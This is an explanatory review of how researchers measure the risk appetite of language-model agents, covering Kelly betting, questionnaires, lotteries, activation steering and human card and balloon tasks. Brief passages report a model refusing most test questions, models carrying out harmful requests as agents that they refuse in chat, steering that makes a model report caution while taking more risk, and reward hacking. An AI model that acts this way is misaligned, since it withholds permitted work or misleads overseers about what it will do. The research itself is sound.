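# Measuring the risk appetite of language model agents in sequential tasks with feedback

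## What is the risk appetite of a language model agent?

The risk appetite of a language model agent is how much chance of loss, or how wide a spread of outcomes, the agent accepts for a given expected gain. Developers give these agents jobs such as writing software, researching a question or operating a computer, all of which involve small risks. For example, a coding agent can run every test before it changes a live system, or skip the tests and save an hour. The concept comes from economics and psychology, where researchers have long tried to measure risk appetite in people. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, describe risk preference as an umbrella term for a person's appetite for risk.

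### From one answer to a chain of decisions

A language model on its own produces text in reply to a prompt. A developer turns it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that supplies the model's inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model requests an action, and the scaffold executes it and adds the result to the model's input before the next request. Earlier steps stay in the conversation as short-term memory.

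Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the scaffold together. For instance, if the scaffold drops old results from memory, the agent cannot react to a loss it took ten rounds ago, even if the model would have reacted with the full history available.

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) places an agent in a betting environment built around the 2023–24 English Premier League season. This is closer to an agent's work than the simplest kind of test, which has one prompt, one response and a grading rule. On each of 120 matchdays, the agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds, builds or revises a forecasting model, and places bets from its current bankroll. It then receives the results, its new balance and updated player statistics. A losing bet leaves less money for later bets, and a lucky win can make the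 agent overestimate its skill.

*Seq@K* (2026) scores models on whether they solve a task within a set number of attempts, with feedback after each failure. The resulting ranking can differ from the ranking from independent attempts. This result concerns task success rather than risk, but it is a reason to doubt that one-off answers will rank agents correctly on risk.

### Expected value and certainty equivalent

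A gamble that pays $100 with a 50% chance and nothing otherwise has an expected value of $50, which is the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities (0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0). An agent's certainty equivalent is the sure sum it finds exactly as good as the gamble. If that sum is $40, the agent is giving up $10 of expected value to avoid the risk, and economists call it risk-averse. A risk-neutral agent has a certainty equivalent of $50, and a risk-seeking agent has a higher one, perhaps $60.

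Risk aversion comes in degrees. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) works through the same gamble with a utility function, which is a formula for how much the agent values a sum of money. The function is u(x) = −e^(−αx), where x is the amount of money and a larger α means more aversion to risk. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the average of e^(−αx) over the two outcomes is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 = 0.684, and the certainty equivalent is −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. An agent that is indifferent at $40 has an α of roughly 0.008. Both agents would still take a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

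A certainty equivalent does not show why an agent turned down a gamble. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who picks a small guaranteed sum over a small chance of a large one may dislike risk, or may have no use for the larger sum. The problem is worse for a language model, because it has no living expenses and we don't know how much it values a dollar.

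### Known odds, unknown odds and misjudged odds

In the $100 gamble, the agent knows the odds. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, called such cases "risk" and used "uncertainty" for outcomes whose probabilities nobody can measure. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, call a situation uncertain if its probabilities are unknown or hard to estimate accurately. This broader definition suits agents better. In many sequential tasks, an agent begins under uncertainty and moves towards risk as results come in. For example, an agent drawing from an unfamiliar deck of cards knows a good deal about it by the hundredth draw. People choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they read them. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tests 20 language models for a similar difference by comparing their choices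 when the prompt states the odds with their choices when it gives a history of outcomes.

When the odds are uncertain, an agent may choose cautiously because it is averse to risk or because it underestimates its chance of winning, and an observer who sees only its choices cannot tell which. Suppose two agents both take a sure $40 over the $100 coin flip. One correctly puts the chance of winning at 50% but dislikes the spread of outcomes. The other is risk-neutral but wrongly puts the chance at 30%, so it values the gamble at $30.

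Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate risk appetite from risk perception in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. They gave 100 people and six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, three tasks: steering a drone, triaging patients and allocating investments. Each participant first rated how risky the situation was, then chose an action on an ordered scale from cautious to aggressive. The researchers fitted a curve from rating to action so that they would not mistake a model that sees little danger for one that is willing to take risks. Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness across all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive model with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. This is decent evidence that appetite and perception can be measured separately, though the study covers only six models and the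 method assumes that each model's stated rating is its real estimate of the danger.

### Why repeated stakes change the problem

Repetition matters most when the stakes carry over from one round to the next. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) describe a repeated bet on a fair coin. Heads increases the player's total wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. Expected wealth after one round is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05 times current wealth, so a risk-neutral agent always accepts.

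The four equally likely results for a player who starts with $100 and plays twice are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, which matches a gain of 5% a round, but three players in four lose money. One head and one tail together multiply the balance by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. The typical balance therefore shrinks by about 5% a round while the average grows by 5%. After 100 rounds the average balance is around $13,000, the median is 52 cents, and about one player in seven is ahead. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) attributes the rising average to the very few players whose wealth grows exponentially while almost everyone else ends up with next to nothing.

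The coin is worth betting on, but the size of the stake is the problem. KellyBench is named after John Kelly, who worked out in 1956 that a bettor should stake the share of wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, because that share also gives the fastest long-run growth. For this coin, the share is one quarter.

| Share of the balance at stake each round | Change in expected value per round | Change in typical balance per round |
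|---|---|---|
| 25% | +1.25% | +0.6% |
| 50% | +2.5% | 0% |
| 100% | +5% | −5.1% |

An agent that maximises expected value in each round stakes everything every time, and over many rounds it almost certainly ruins itself. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) makes the same point about software that learns from rewards: maximising the expected reward at each step can produce a policy with negative long-run growth. This is a real risk for language models. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models are more likely than older ones to choose by expected value in one-off gambles, although Claude Opus 5 is an exception and is more risk-averse. Choosing by expected value is sensible for a single small bet, but an agent that did the same in repeated bets on this coin would almost certainly ruin itself.

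Peters and Adamou conclude more broadly that standard economic theory is wrong to average over imagined worlds when the player will live through only one. The statistician Andrew Gelman disagrees (*in this particular battle between physicists and economists*, 2020). He replies that economists already know that one bet differs from 50 in a row, and that nobody can judge the bet without knowing whether the $100 is spare cash or a poor farmer's seed money. Neither side disputes the arithmetic. Standard theory can also explain refusing the full-stake bet, because an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would refuse it.

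The same choice in a test can therefore be prudent or reckless, depending on whether the balance carries over to the next choice. People seem to respond to this difference. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019), participants became more risk-averse when gains and losses multiplied their wealth than when they added to or subtracted from it.

### Three tendencies to measure

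In sequential tasks, researchers look at an agent's willingness to take risks, its impulsivity, and its response to losses. An impulsive agent acts before gathering available information, or takes a small reward now instead of a larger one later. An agent that takes more risk after a loss, typically to win the money back, is chasing its losses. Loss aversion, by contrast, means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, and it often leads to smaller bets.

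There is some reason to separate risk appetite from impulsivity. The brain-imaging study *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* relies on a statistical analysis of 39 measures of risk-taking in people, in which impulsivity was a separate factor from general risk preference. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists risk aversion and the discounting of delayed rewards as separate items among 28 tendencies for AI systems. A researcher can measure responses to losses by tracking the size of each bet relative to the balance after a losing round, as *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) does.

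All of these are tendencies, meaning what a system usually does, rather than capabilities, meaning what it can do if it tries. Many papers call a tendency a "propensity". *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that can instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains.

A betting task can show both capability and risk appetite. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), models saw ten boxes in two colours, one of which hid a coin, and bet on the colour of that box. Every model almost always picked the more common colour, so their capability was near the ceiling, but they differed in how much they bet. DeepSeek and one of the GPT models staked around 90% whether the split was 6:4 or 9:1. If winnings carried over at even money, the stake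 under Kelly's rule would be 20% at 6:4, and the typical balance of a player staking 90% would fall by about 41% a round.

Risk aversion is also scored differently from capability, because an agent can have too much or too little of it, whereas more capability never hurts. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so an over-cautious agent that takes the sure $10 and a reckless one that takes the 1% chance both miss the best option. The paper's model makes the probability of success proportional to σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)), where θ is the agent's level of risk aversion, b₁ and b₂ are the edges of the band that suits the task, a sets how sharp the edges are, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1.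 After scaling, success is certain in the middle of the band and falls to about one half at either edge.

"Appetite" here is a label for a pattern in behaviour, and an agent doesn't have to feel anything to show it. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach. It treats its behavioural terms as names for clusters of outputs under a scoring rule, and notes that many incompatible accounts of what happens inside the model could fit the same outputs.

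### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats or rewords it. Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish test-retest reliability, where the model gets the same prompt again, from parallel-forms reliability, where the wording or the order of the options changes but the gamble does not. Repeating a prompt is easy with a language model, and it is necessary because an agent's behaviour varies between runs.

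A test meets the harder standard of validity if it measures what its makers say it measures and predicts behaviour outside the test. One common check is whether two tests of the same trait agree, which is called convergent validity. Zhu and colleagues cite conventional correlation thresholds of 0.8 between repeated sittings of one test and 0.5 between two tests of the same trait.

Measures of risk preference in people often meet neither standard. Pooling data from 579,114 respondents, Bagaïni and colleagues estimated reliability at about 0.61 for self-reported willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural tasks, and found low agreement across measures. Some of that disagreement is noise. The correlation between two noisy tests can be no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which here is √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39, so a self-report and a behavioural task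 would fall short of the 0.5 threshold even if they measured exactly the same trait.

Language models may have the opposite problem. A model that computes the expected value each time will give nearly the same answer on every run, so the test will look reliable, but the answer may reveal little about how the same model acts inside a scaffold. Mikaelson and colleagues state that answers about lotteries are not guaranteed to predict how agents act in settings that matter for safety. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suspect that answers and actions differ widely, because a test prompt states the relevant facts in a few lines, while a working agent has to find them among emails, files and chat messages.

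## How far do questionnaires and single gambles go?

Questionnaires and single gambles are the easiest ways to measure a model's risk appetite, because they don't require an environment for the model to act in. Studies from 2026 suggest that questionnaires roughly predict the advice a model writes, but that gambles do not. It is not yet known whether either method predicts what an agent does, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

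### A questionnaire item and a price list

The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT) is a common questionnaire. It lists 30 risky activities, such as "Taking a skydiving class", and respondents rate how likely they would be to do each one, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The activities cover money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life, because people who take risks in one area may avoid them in another. The score is an average of the ratings.

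Language models cannot skydive, so Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, told each model to suppose that it was in the situation and answer from its own preferences. Grok 4.20 gave the skydiving class a 6 and described its personality as drawn to exploration. GPT-5.6 Terra gave it a 3 after noting that it has no personal preferences and cannot take classes.

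Economists prefer to watch people choose. In a multiple price list, each row offers a choice between the same gamble and a different sure sum. The gamble might be a 50% chance of $20 and otherwise nothing, with sure sums rising from $0 to $20. Most people start with the gamble and switch to the sure sum further down the list. Someone who chooses the gamble over $7 but takes $8 over the gamble has a certainty equivalent of about $7.50, compared with the gamble's expected value of $10. With human participants, the researcher can pay out one row at random so that the choices have consequences, but there is no obvious way to pay a model.

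Researchers have given gambles to language models since GPT-3. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reviews this early work, which found that GPT-3 shared several human biases, such as a preference for sure outcomes, and that these biases were weaker in later models. The study also tested GPT-4o using cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people judge gambles. The theory values a gain of x dollars at x^α and a loss of x dollars at −λx^β. The exponents set how quickly extra dollars lose their importance, and λ is the strength of loss aversion. The median values for people are 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ. Leaving aside the theory's adjustment for probabilities, a person with these values accepts a coin flip that could lose $100 only if it could win at least about $250.

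GPT-4o behaved as a risk-neutral agent. This changed when the prompt gave it a different personality, so the result describes the model under one prompt. The method also mattered. In an earlier study's version of the price list, GPT-4o often misread the size of the guaranteed amounts when the gamble had a negative expected value.

### Surveys predict written advice and lotteries do not

Fish and colleagues tested whether questionnaires or single gambles predict behavior that matters when people use the models. They ran 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and recruited 840 people. In one experiment, 254 people each wrote two dilemmas from their own lives, such as whether to pay for training in a new career that might come to nothing. Every model replied to all 508 dilemmas. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared the replies in pairs and judged which gave the riskier advice.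 A statistical model turned these comparisons into one score per model, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

The analysis covers only 29 of the 54 models. The researchers dropped models that scored below 95% on a test of basic reasoning about risk, and models whose answers varied too much when asked the same question again. Attention checks, comprehension checks and a screen for AI-written text reduced the human sample from 840 to 547. The cutoffs for models were lenient, and it makes sense to leave out a model with no stable score, but the findings apply only to models that answer competently and consistently.

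Among the 29 models, those with higher DOSPERT scores tended to write riskier advice and to prefer riskier advice when rating a bold reply from Grok 4.20 against a cautious one from GPT-5.6 Terra. Scores from the price lists predicted neither. In people, DOSPERT scores predicted which advice participants preferred but not how risky their own written advice was. The "human-like" in the paper's title therefore applies to the link between DOSPERT scores and preferred advice, but not to the link between DOSPERT scores and written advice.

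Scores on the DOSPERT risk-taking questionnaire account for about 28% of the variation between models in preferred advice, but less than 2% of the variation between people. The practical effect on written advice is small. One extra point on the seven-point scale raised the chance that a model recommended the riskier option by about 5 percentage points. The 29 models' scores span only 1.3 points, so the fitted gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models is about 6.5 percentage points.

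This result has other limitations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made 23 of the 29 models, and models from one company tend to have similar scores, so the sample is effectively smaller than 29. The judge model agreed exactly with people about which reply was riskier in 66% of pairs, against 39% by chance. However, two other judge models ranked the 29 almost identically, and the researchers found no sign that models were simply matching the risk attitude of the person asking. Of seven newer models they also tried, two failed the entry checks, and the other five, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, roughly followed the trend.

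The small price lists offered a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10 against sure sums from $0 to $10. They failed because many models treated the choice as an arithmetic problem. Fourteen of the 29 models got exactly the same score, −0.017, which is what an agent would get if it maximised expected value and took the sure money in a tie. Such an agent's certainty equivalents are $2.50, $4.50 and $7.50, while the expected values are $2.50, $5 and $7.50. The average shortfall is 17 cents, or 1.7% of the $10 prize. The human participants' scores were spread about ten times as widely.

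Larger sums revealed differences between models. Given a choice between a sure $30,000 and a 1% chance of $10 million, Grok 4.20 took the gamble, which has an expected value of $100,000. Claude Opus 5 took the sure money and wrote that nobody could repeat the gamble often enough for the average to matter. But a model's choices in the large lotteries did not predict its advice either, so small stakes cannot be the only reason that lottery choices fail to predict advice.

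The five models' scores on these measures are only loosely related. The lottery columns show the certainty equivalent minus the expected value, as a share of the prize for small lotteries and of the expected value for large ones. Negative numbers mean caution. The average advice score is zero, and higher scores mean riskier advice.

| Model | DOSPERT | Small lotteries | Large lotteries | Written advice |
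|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.34 | −1.3% | −13% | +0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.08 | −4.3% | −43% | +0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.54 | −1.7% | −39% | −0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.46 | −3.3% | −40% | +0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.27 | −1.7% | −42% | +0.04 |

GPT-4.1 has a below-average score on the DOSPERT questionnaire but gave the riskiest advice of all 29 models. Claude Opus 5 is bold on the questionnaire but cautious with large lotteries, as are most of Anthropic's models. Fish and colleagues suggest that Opus 5's questionnaire score reflects openness to new experiences and its lottery score reflects caution about money. This is plausible, but a simple split between money and adventure does not easily explain why the mismatch remained when they used only DOSPERT's financial questions.

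Giving written advice is closer to real use than rating skydiving on a questionnaire, but it is still a single answer. A model that recommends a career change gets no feedback on the outcome, and the person bears any loss. An agent has to act on its own decision and then decide again with whatever resources remain.

### Newer models mostly follow the expected value

In a study also published in November 2026, Mikaelson and colleagues used gambles and varied the wording, the stakes, the beneficiary and the setting. Their basic test offered a choice between a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The certainty equivalent of OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. About 9.5 counts as risk-neutral here, because a model that takes the sure amount when it equals the gamble's average payoff of 10 switches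 to it between 9 and 10.

The older models were no worse at arithmetic than the newer ones. Except for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, they nearly always stated an expected value, even when they chose against it, and the figure was rarely wrong. They then gave details of the scenario more weight than the number. Newer models more often go straight from the calculation to the choice. Mikaelson and colleagues base this on the models' written explanations, which may not show what drove a choice.

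A model that is risk-neutral in a small bet can be risk-averse in a large one. The researchers offered models coin flips that paid 50% more or 50% less than an expected value, which they raised from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10 but would give up about 8% of the expected value to avoid the gamble at $10 million. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure rose from about 5% to 15%, and for Claude Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. Sonnet 5 would therefore take a sure $7.6 million over a coin flip between $5 million and $15 million. Two weaker models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to neutral at all stakes. Someone who tests a model with $100 bets may therefore find it more cautious than expected when it manages a pension fund.

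In the token gamble, the certainty equivalents of five of nine models also depended on whether the model was choosing for itself, for a human or for another AI system. All five were most cautious when choosing for the human. The table shows these five and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose certainty equivalent did not depend on the beneficiary.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
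| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Most models became even more cautious when the prompt attached a consequence to the tokens, such as money for the human or extra computing power for the AI system.

Claude Opus 5 is the main exception to the drift towards risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote 13 realistic scenarios, and Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse in only one, which concerned a teachers' pension fund. In another scenario, the model chose how many of every 100 decisions it could make without human review. Opus 5 preferred a guaranteed 14 to a coin flip between 80 and 10, which has an expected value of 45. It explained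 that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its errors. A model that does not want more independence has little reason to gamble for it, so this choice may not reflect risk aversion, even though it would look extremely risk-averse on a price list.

Opus 5 is also the least consistent of the four frontier models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested for stability. The standard deviation of its certainty equivalent over repeated runs was 0.31 tokens, compared with less than 0.04 for each of the other three. The accompanying text incorrectly describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable", although a higher standard deviation means a less stable model. Opus 5's certainty equivalent also moved by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether the prompt listed all the sure amounts together or one at a time. That is more than the 1.1-token difference between its choices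 for itself and for a human, so the layout of the test can matter as much as who benefits.

Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the analysis. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

Mikaelson and colleagues leave to future research whether a model's risk profile predicts risky conduct such as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They also used only even odds, while many safety problems involve a small chance of a very bad outcome.

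### From a model's answers to an agent's actions

In March 2026, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young gave general reasons to doubt that a model's answers carry over to an agent. They wrote about questionnaires on safety and ethics, but the argument applies equally to questionnaires on risk. Judging an agent by a model's answers assumes that behaviour stays the same when a developer puts a scaffold around the model. They point to four changes that could make this assumption false.

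In a sequential task, an agent has to gather the relevant facts, and often the odds, instead of reading them in a short prompt as it would in a questionnaire or single gamble.

The available actions also differ. Each row of a price list has two options, while an agent in a sequential task can often look for more information, take a smaller position or do something the test's designer never thought of.

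A single question also cannot show how an agent's earlier steps affect its later ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, for example, cite evidence that models make more mistakes when their own earlier replies contain errors.

Finally, a model may process a task differently when it acts as an agent than when it answers a questionnaire or a single gamble, because a scaffold can prompt it to plan, break up the task or consult a memory. One simple scaffold raised success in an arithmetic game from about 7% to as much as 74%.

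The evidence for these points is uneven. The arithmetic game shows that scaffolds change what a model can do, but not that they change how much risk it accepts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also rely on studies in which trivial rewording changed a model's answers. For simple gambles, this is no longer true of every leading model. Mikaelson and colleagues tried dozens of rewordings, and most barely changed the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6.

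The most relevant evidence compares the same model in a chat and as an agent. In several studies, models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents. This is a worrying change in tendency rather than ability. However, it concerns obedience to harmful requests, and an agent that refuses less often could still be careful with money.

The argument also sets a strict standard. A questionnaire can be useful even if an agent behaves differently from the model inside it, as long as models that score as bolder also make bolder agents. Fish and colleagues checked for this kind of agreement between DOSPERT scores and written advice. The same check is possible with agents, and until someone runs it for a given test, a developer should not treat that test's score as a forecast of how an agent will behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the question is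 open and that their evidence is preliminary.

Researchers can use ordinary gambles to study part of the change from one decision to many. *Large language models capable of distinguishing between single and repeated gambles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on gambles such as an even chance of winning 2,000 yuan or losing 500. Both models, though old, accepted more often when the gamble was repeated. The fitted results imply that GPT-4 accepted about 74% of single gambles and 87% of repeated ones, and GPT-3.5 about 87% and 92%. This is sensible, because a series of favourable bets with fixed stakes is less likely to end in a loss than one bet. However, these acceptance rates do not show what a model does after losing three times in a row.

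### Steering what a model reports and what it chooses

If a model has one underlying risk appetite, changing it should change both its questionnaire answers and its choices in a task. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026) with activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the numbers inside a model while it processes text. To find a direction for risk-taking, for example, they recorded the model's internal activity under descriptions of a risk-taker and of a cautious person, and took the average difference. They then added this direction, at a matched strength, while the model filled in a questionnaire and, separately, while it did a task.

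The models were small open versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Ministral 3 and OLMo 3, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questionnaires were DOSPERT and a general personality inventory. The two tasks were the Columbia task, where each extra card may earn points or be a loss card, and the Balloon task, where each pump earns money but might burst the balloon. An effect counted only if it clearly exceeded the effects of random directions.

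Steering models with directions from trait descriptions changed their questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 cases and their task choices in none of 40. Stronger steering did not change the task choices either. A model could describe itself as much more adventurous and still turn about as many cards as before.

Kocielnik and colleagues also built directions from the model's own choices, by comparing its activity on boards where it would turn many cards with its activity on boards where it would turn few. These directions changed the task choices in all 16 cases and had little effect on the questionnaires. But they kept an average of only 7% of their effect on the other task, which suggests that they captured something specific to cards or balloons rather than a general appetite for risk.

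Only directions from explicit instructions, such as to flip as many cards as possible, often changed both answers and choices. About a third of their effect on choices remained after the researchers removed cues about large quantities. When the researchers combined a direction for bolder answers with one for more cautious choices, or the reverse, answers and choices shifted opposite ways in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's weights could therefore make it report caution while it takes more risk.

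The "behaviour" in this study is also a kind of answer. The model stated in advance how many cards it would turn or pumps it would make, without seeing any outcomes. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each number instead of letting it write out a reply. The study is strong evidence that small models' self-descriptions can be inconsistent with their numerical choices, but it does not test an agent that turns one card, sees the result and decides whether to turn another.

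### Why a survey might predict advice but not card choices

These results and those of Fish and colleagues can both be right, though they seem at first to conflict. Fish and colleagues found that the same questionnaire does predict something about a model.

The two studies most likely seem to disagree because they predicted different things. Written advice is close to self-description, because in both the model puts an attitude into words. Choosing how many cards to turn is closer to a lottery, where the model weighs payoffs against probabilities. On this reading, the studies agree. Fish and colleagues found that questionnaire answers were related to advice but not to lottery choices, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that changing the questionnaire answers did not change the card choices.

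One study compared finished models, while the other intervened inside a single model. A company's training might make a model rate skydiving more highly on a questionnaire and recommend bolder career moves, even if the two depend on separate internal processes. The questionnaire would then help a developer choose between existing models. It would be a poor check on whether a new prompt or extra training had changed what a model does, because either could change only the questionnaire answers.

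The models also differed. Fish and colleagues kept only those that passed their tests of competence and consistency, and found that more capable models had more coherent risk preferences. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters might not have passed. Reasoning may also matter. When Fish and colleagues set the models to their lowest reasoning level, the questionnaire no longer predicted written advice, and Kocielnik and colleagues did not let their models reason before answering. A link between self-report and choice may exist in larger models that reason before they answer.

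One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would take a large open-weight model that reasons, steer it with a direction derived from trait descriptions, and record the advice it writes, the number of cards it says it would turn, and the number it turns when it sees each result. If only the advice changes, then questionnaires measure how a model talks about risk. If all three change, the gap that Kocielnik and colleagues found probably arose because the models were small or answered without reasoning, and a questionnaire could be a useful first check on an agent.

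## How do balloon, card and betting tasks measure risk in people?

Psychologists and neurologists have long tested people with tasks that show the result of each choice before the next one. Researchers now give four of these tasks to language models. Two hide the odds, so the player has to learn them, and two show the odds from the start.

| Task | Odds | What a loss costs | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
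| Balloon | Hidden | The money earned on that balloon | Average pumps on unburst balloons |
| Iowa | Hidden | A penalty from the running total | Cards from good decks minus cards from bad decks |
| Columbia | Shown | A stated penalty, and the round ends | Average number of cards turned |
| Cambridge | Shown | The stake, which is a share of current points | Average stake, and how closely it follows the odds |

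### The balloon task

*Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking* (Lejuez, Read and colleagues, 2002) introduced the Balloon Analogue Risk Task to observe people taking risks instead of asking them about it. The player clicks a button to inflate a virtual balloon, and each pump adds 5 cents to a temporary account. The player can bank the money at any point but loses it if the balloon bursts first. The original task has 90 balloons in several colours with different burst ranges, while many later versions have 30 of one colour. Players usually don't know how the computer decides when a balloon bursts.

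Under the usual rule, as *Harshness and unpredictability during childhood* describes it, the computer draws a number from 1 to 128 at each pump, without replacement, and the balloon bursts if the number is 1. The chance of a burst is 1/128 on the first pump, 1/127 on the second, and so on, which makes every burst point from 1 to 128 equally likely. A player who plans to stop at k pumps succeeds with probability (128 − k)/128 and so earns, on average, the value of k(128 − k)/128 pumps. This average is highest at k = 64, where it equals the value of 32 pumps, or $1.60 a balloon at 5 cents a pump.

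Considering each pump separately gives the same answer. After 63 safe pumps, 65 numbers remain, so the next pump has a 64 in 65 chance of gaining one unit and a 1 in 65 chance of losing 63, which makes it just worth making. After 64 safe pumps, the next pump has a 63 in 64 chance of gaining one unit and a 1 in 64 chance of losing 64, so it is no longer worth making.

Planning 32 pumps and planning 96 pumps both earn 24 units on average, the first with a 75% chance of 32 units and the second with a 25% chance of 96. Planning more pumps raises both risk and average earnings up to 64 pumps, after which risk keeps rising and average earnings fall. But someone who stops at 32 without knowing the burst range might be cautious, or might wrongly think the balloon is fragile.

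The most common score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. *Effects of Age and Initial Risk Perception on Balloon Analog Risk Task* explains that burst balloons are left out because a burst forces the player to stop, so the player did not choose the number of pumps. If a player always aims for 64 pumps, about half the balloons burst and the rest all get 64, so the score equals the player's target. Including the burst balloons would lower the average to about 48.

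The score is biased downward if the player's target varies, because balloons with higher targets burst more often and burst balloons are left out of the average. Suppose a player aims for 32 pumps on half the balloons and 96 on the other half, so the average target is again 64. Three quarters of the 32-pump balloons survive but only one quarter of the 96-pump balloons do, so the average over unburst balloons is 0.75 × 32 + 0.25 × 96 = 48. A player who aims for 64 every time would score 64.

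An automatic version avoids this bias by having the player choose the number of pumps before the balloon inflates. *Examining the reliability and validity of two versions* used this version and averaged the chosen number over all 30 balloons, including those that burst. Its participants also knew that balloons burst after 64 pumps on average, so they had less to learn. But in this version the player no longer decides before each pump whether to risk a growing sum.

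### The Iowa task

A patient known as E.V.R., who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower middle part of the front of the brain), repeatedly made decisions that harmed him and did not learn from them, yet he did well on standard tests of memory and reasoning. Neurologists at the University of Iowa designed a card game to reproduce and detect this problem in the laboratory, which they described in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994).

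The player starts with a $2,000 loan of play money and picks cards one at a time from four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty that the player sees only after turning the card. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player does not know this in advance. The table combines the original payoffs with the penalty sizes in *Autistic Adults Avoid Unpredictability in Decision-Making*. The last column gives the standard deviation of one card's net result, which measures how widely the results are spread.

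| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards | Spread per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 | About $135 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 | $375 |
| C | $50 | Five, of about $50 | +$250 | About $25 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 | $75 |

The best play is to try all four decks and then settle on C and D. The net score is the number of cards drawn from C and D minus the number drawn from A and B. Someone who picks at random scores about zero.

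Bechara and colleagues compared six patients like E.V.R. with 44 healthy people and nine patients with brain damage elsewhere. The healthy people tried every deck, returned to A and B for a while, and then moved mostly to C and D. The nine comparison patients did about as well. E.V.R. and the similar patients kept going back to A and B. They avoided a deck after a heavy loss, as healthy people do, but only for a few cards. In an unpublished variant with immediate penalties and delayed rewards, the penalties influenced these patients more than the rewards did. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences in general rather than greedy for rewards or indifferent to losses.

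This theory is about foresight, and the net score is a doubtful measure of risk appetite. The good decks have both a higher expected value and a smaller spread, so risk-averse and risk-neutral players would both choose them after learning the payoffs. A preference for D over C, or for B over A, is better evidence of a taste for risk because the decks in each pair have the same expected value, but the net score doesn't count these preferences.

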